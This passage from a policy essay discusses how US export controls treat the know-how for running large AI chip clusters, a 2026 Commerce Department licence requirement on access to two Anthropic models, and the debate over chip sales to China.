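Much of the know-how for running clusters nevertheless falls outside these controls. For many products, BIS controls technology for "use", which it defines as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. It has interpreted that definition as requiring all six, and advice on how to divide a model among chips, or when to replace a slow server, would rarely cover them all.

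Published information is also exempt. An engineer generally needs no licence to share something that anyone can obtain and pass on freely, such as a paper, an open conference talk or open-source code. The main exceptions concern encryption software. Huawei's engineers can therefore read Meta's paper on training with 100,000 GPUs as easily as Google's engineers can.

Private information is different, particularly if the recipient is on the Entity List, which names organisations that cannot receive American products and technology without a licence. The United States added Huawei to the list in 2019, so an American company would need a licence to send Huawei its internal notes on tuning a cluster, even if it could send the same notes to an unlisted Chinese developer without one.

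Another set of rules limits what Americans may do even when they export nothing. US citizens, permanent residents and companies need a licence to support certain activities, including work on weapons of mass destruction, foreign military intelligence and advanced chip production in China. Ordinary commercial work on training a language model is not among them.

Working on Ascend chips carries an additional legal risk. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists guidance on how General Prohibition 10 applies to China's advanced chips. This prohibition bars people from using or servicing a product they know was made or sold in violation of US export rules. An American who helped tune an Ascend cluster could therefore break the law without revealing any controlled technology.

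The most recent rule change took effect on November 19, 2026. The summary in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), covers chips, data centers and chip factories, but includes no control aimed at the skill of running a cluster. The rule also formally removes a control on AI model weights (the parameters of a trained model) that the Biden administration introduced in January 2025 but BIS never enforced.

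The new rule does make practice harder to get. Chinese companies have been renting Nvidia chips in other countries. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data center will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. The threshold equals only about 760 H100s.

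The rule treats data centers that are linked to work together as one, so a company can't avoid it by spreading a single job over several of them. A Chinese developer limited to 760 H100s abroad would learn little about failures among tens of thousands of chips. The rule does not stop the developer from learning on Ascend chips, or on Nvidia chips already in China.

### The licence requirement of June 2026

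The Commerce Department showed in June 2026 that it could restrict foreign staff suddenly. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The letter covered deemed exports and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. The letter gave no specific reason, but Anthropic said the government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards on Fable 5's cybersecurity abilities.

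According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the letter cited a rule on military intelligence and a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known use of US export-control powers of this kind.

Anthropic could not check the nationality of its users at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its own foreign employees lost access too. On June 26, a second letter exempted those employees, certain trusted partners and the partners' foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On June 30, the department withdrew the requirement for both models, including for deemed exports.

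The order concerned access to finished models, not knowledge of how to train them. A similar order on a model in training could still disrupt a cluster if it barred engineers from examining the model's parameters. Engineers often have to do this to find a hardware fault, as Meta's did.

The withdrawal applied only to those two models, but Just Security warns that the government could take similar action against future models from any lab. The department acted through a letter to one company, without first proposing a public rule. A lab that depends on foreign engineers therefore has reason to plan for losing their help suddenly.

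### What restrictions on people and papers would cost

American labs depend heavily on foreign talent. Just Security cites an estimate that, as of July 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. Of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024, 38% earned their undergraduate degrees in China. These figures cover researchers rather than cluster engineers, but the same labs recruit both.

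Licences would be a slow way to manage such a workforce. Each application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work until the government decides. Exceptions let nationals of partner countries receive certain technology without a licence, but Chinese nationals have no comparable exception. Meanwhile, every extra hour engineers need to find a fault in a 100,000-chip cluster wastes 100,000 chip-hours.

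A broad ban on hiring could also spread the know-how it was meant to protect. Engineers who lost their jobs would take their experience with them, and China already runs programmes to recruit such people. Just Security instead recommends plans that limit access to the most sensitive material and vet employees according to what their jobs require. Most would need only basic checks, while the few who could copy a model's parameters or disable its safeguards would face much stricter ones. These plans would also help prevent the theft of internal records, the danger Lohn describes.

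Restricting publication would affect China less than smaller American developers. Chinese companies would still have their own papers and everything already public. New American labs would lose one of the cheapest ways to learn from Meta and Nvidia. American engineers also benefit from work that ByteDance and DeepSeek publish, and those companies might share less if American companies stopped publishing theirs.

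### The dispute over policy

Feith calls computing power China's "principal chokepoint" and wants stronger controls on chips, chipmaking machines and remote access. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* supports this view, forecasting that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's. Patel and colleagues trace the shortage more specifically to the fast memory that each accelerator needs. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's output in 2028 would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory.

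Epoch AI treats weak software as a separate bottleneck for Chinese chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) lists mature software and better networking among the advantages of Nvidia's H200 over Huawei's chips, though the gap narrows where Chinese engineers have tuned their own systems closely. But the United States can't easily use Nvidia's software, CUDA, as a separate chokepoint. CUDA is valuable mainly to people who have Nvidia chips, so denying the chips already denies most of its benefit. Denying the chips also gives Chinese developers a reason to improve the alternative to CUDA.

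Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, cites that incentive in arguing against the controls. He says they push Chinese developers towards Huawei and help it build a rival set of chips and software, which could later compete with Nvidia around the world. Liao takes the warning seriously in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment*, because China may not need chips as good as Nvidia's if it can combine many weaker ones into an effective system. Huang's argument could be right even though Nvidia would profit from selling more chips to China.

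Feith replies that China came to dominate industries such as solar power and batteries without comparable US controls, and that its drive for self-reliance is much older than the chip restrictions. Chhabra says Chinese companies have repeatedly bought a technology until they could make it themselves, then pushed out the foreign supplier. By this reasoning, selling China more chips would help it now without keeping it dependent later.

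Recent events only partly support Huang's argument. The United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025 and approved sales of the stronger H200 that December. Tang and Tran found no sign that this had changed China's plans to replace foreign technology, and DeepSeek went on to publish more software for Ascend. But China had received no H200s by April 2026, according to Feith, perhaps because its own government resisted, so the effect of a large supply is still unknown. Tang and Tran also accept part of Huang's reasoning, warning that each new condition on sales can shorten the time in which American companies still influence China's choices.

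Chip sales would also change what Chinese engineers learn. The Council on Foreign Relations considers a case in which the United States exports three million H200s in one year. That would be enough for 30 clusters of 100,000 chips, each as large as the largest publicly described runs. Chinese engineers could then practise at that scale much sooner than on Ascend, and much of what they learned about layouts and recovery would carry over to Huawei's chips. They would also have less reason to spend time fixing CANN.
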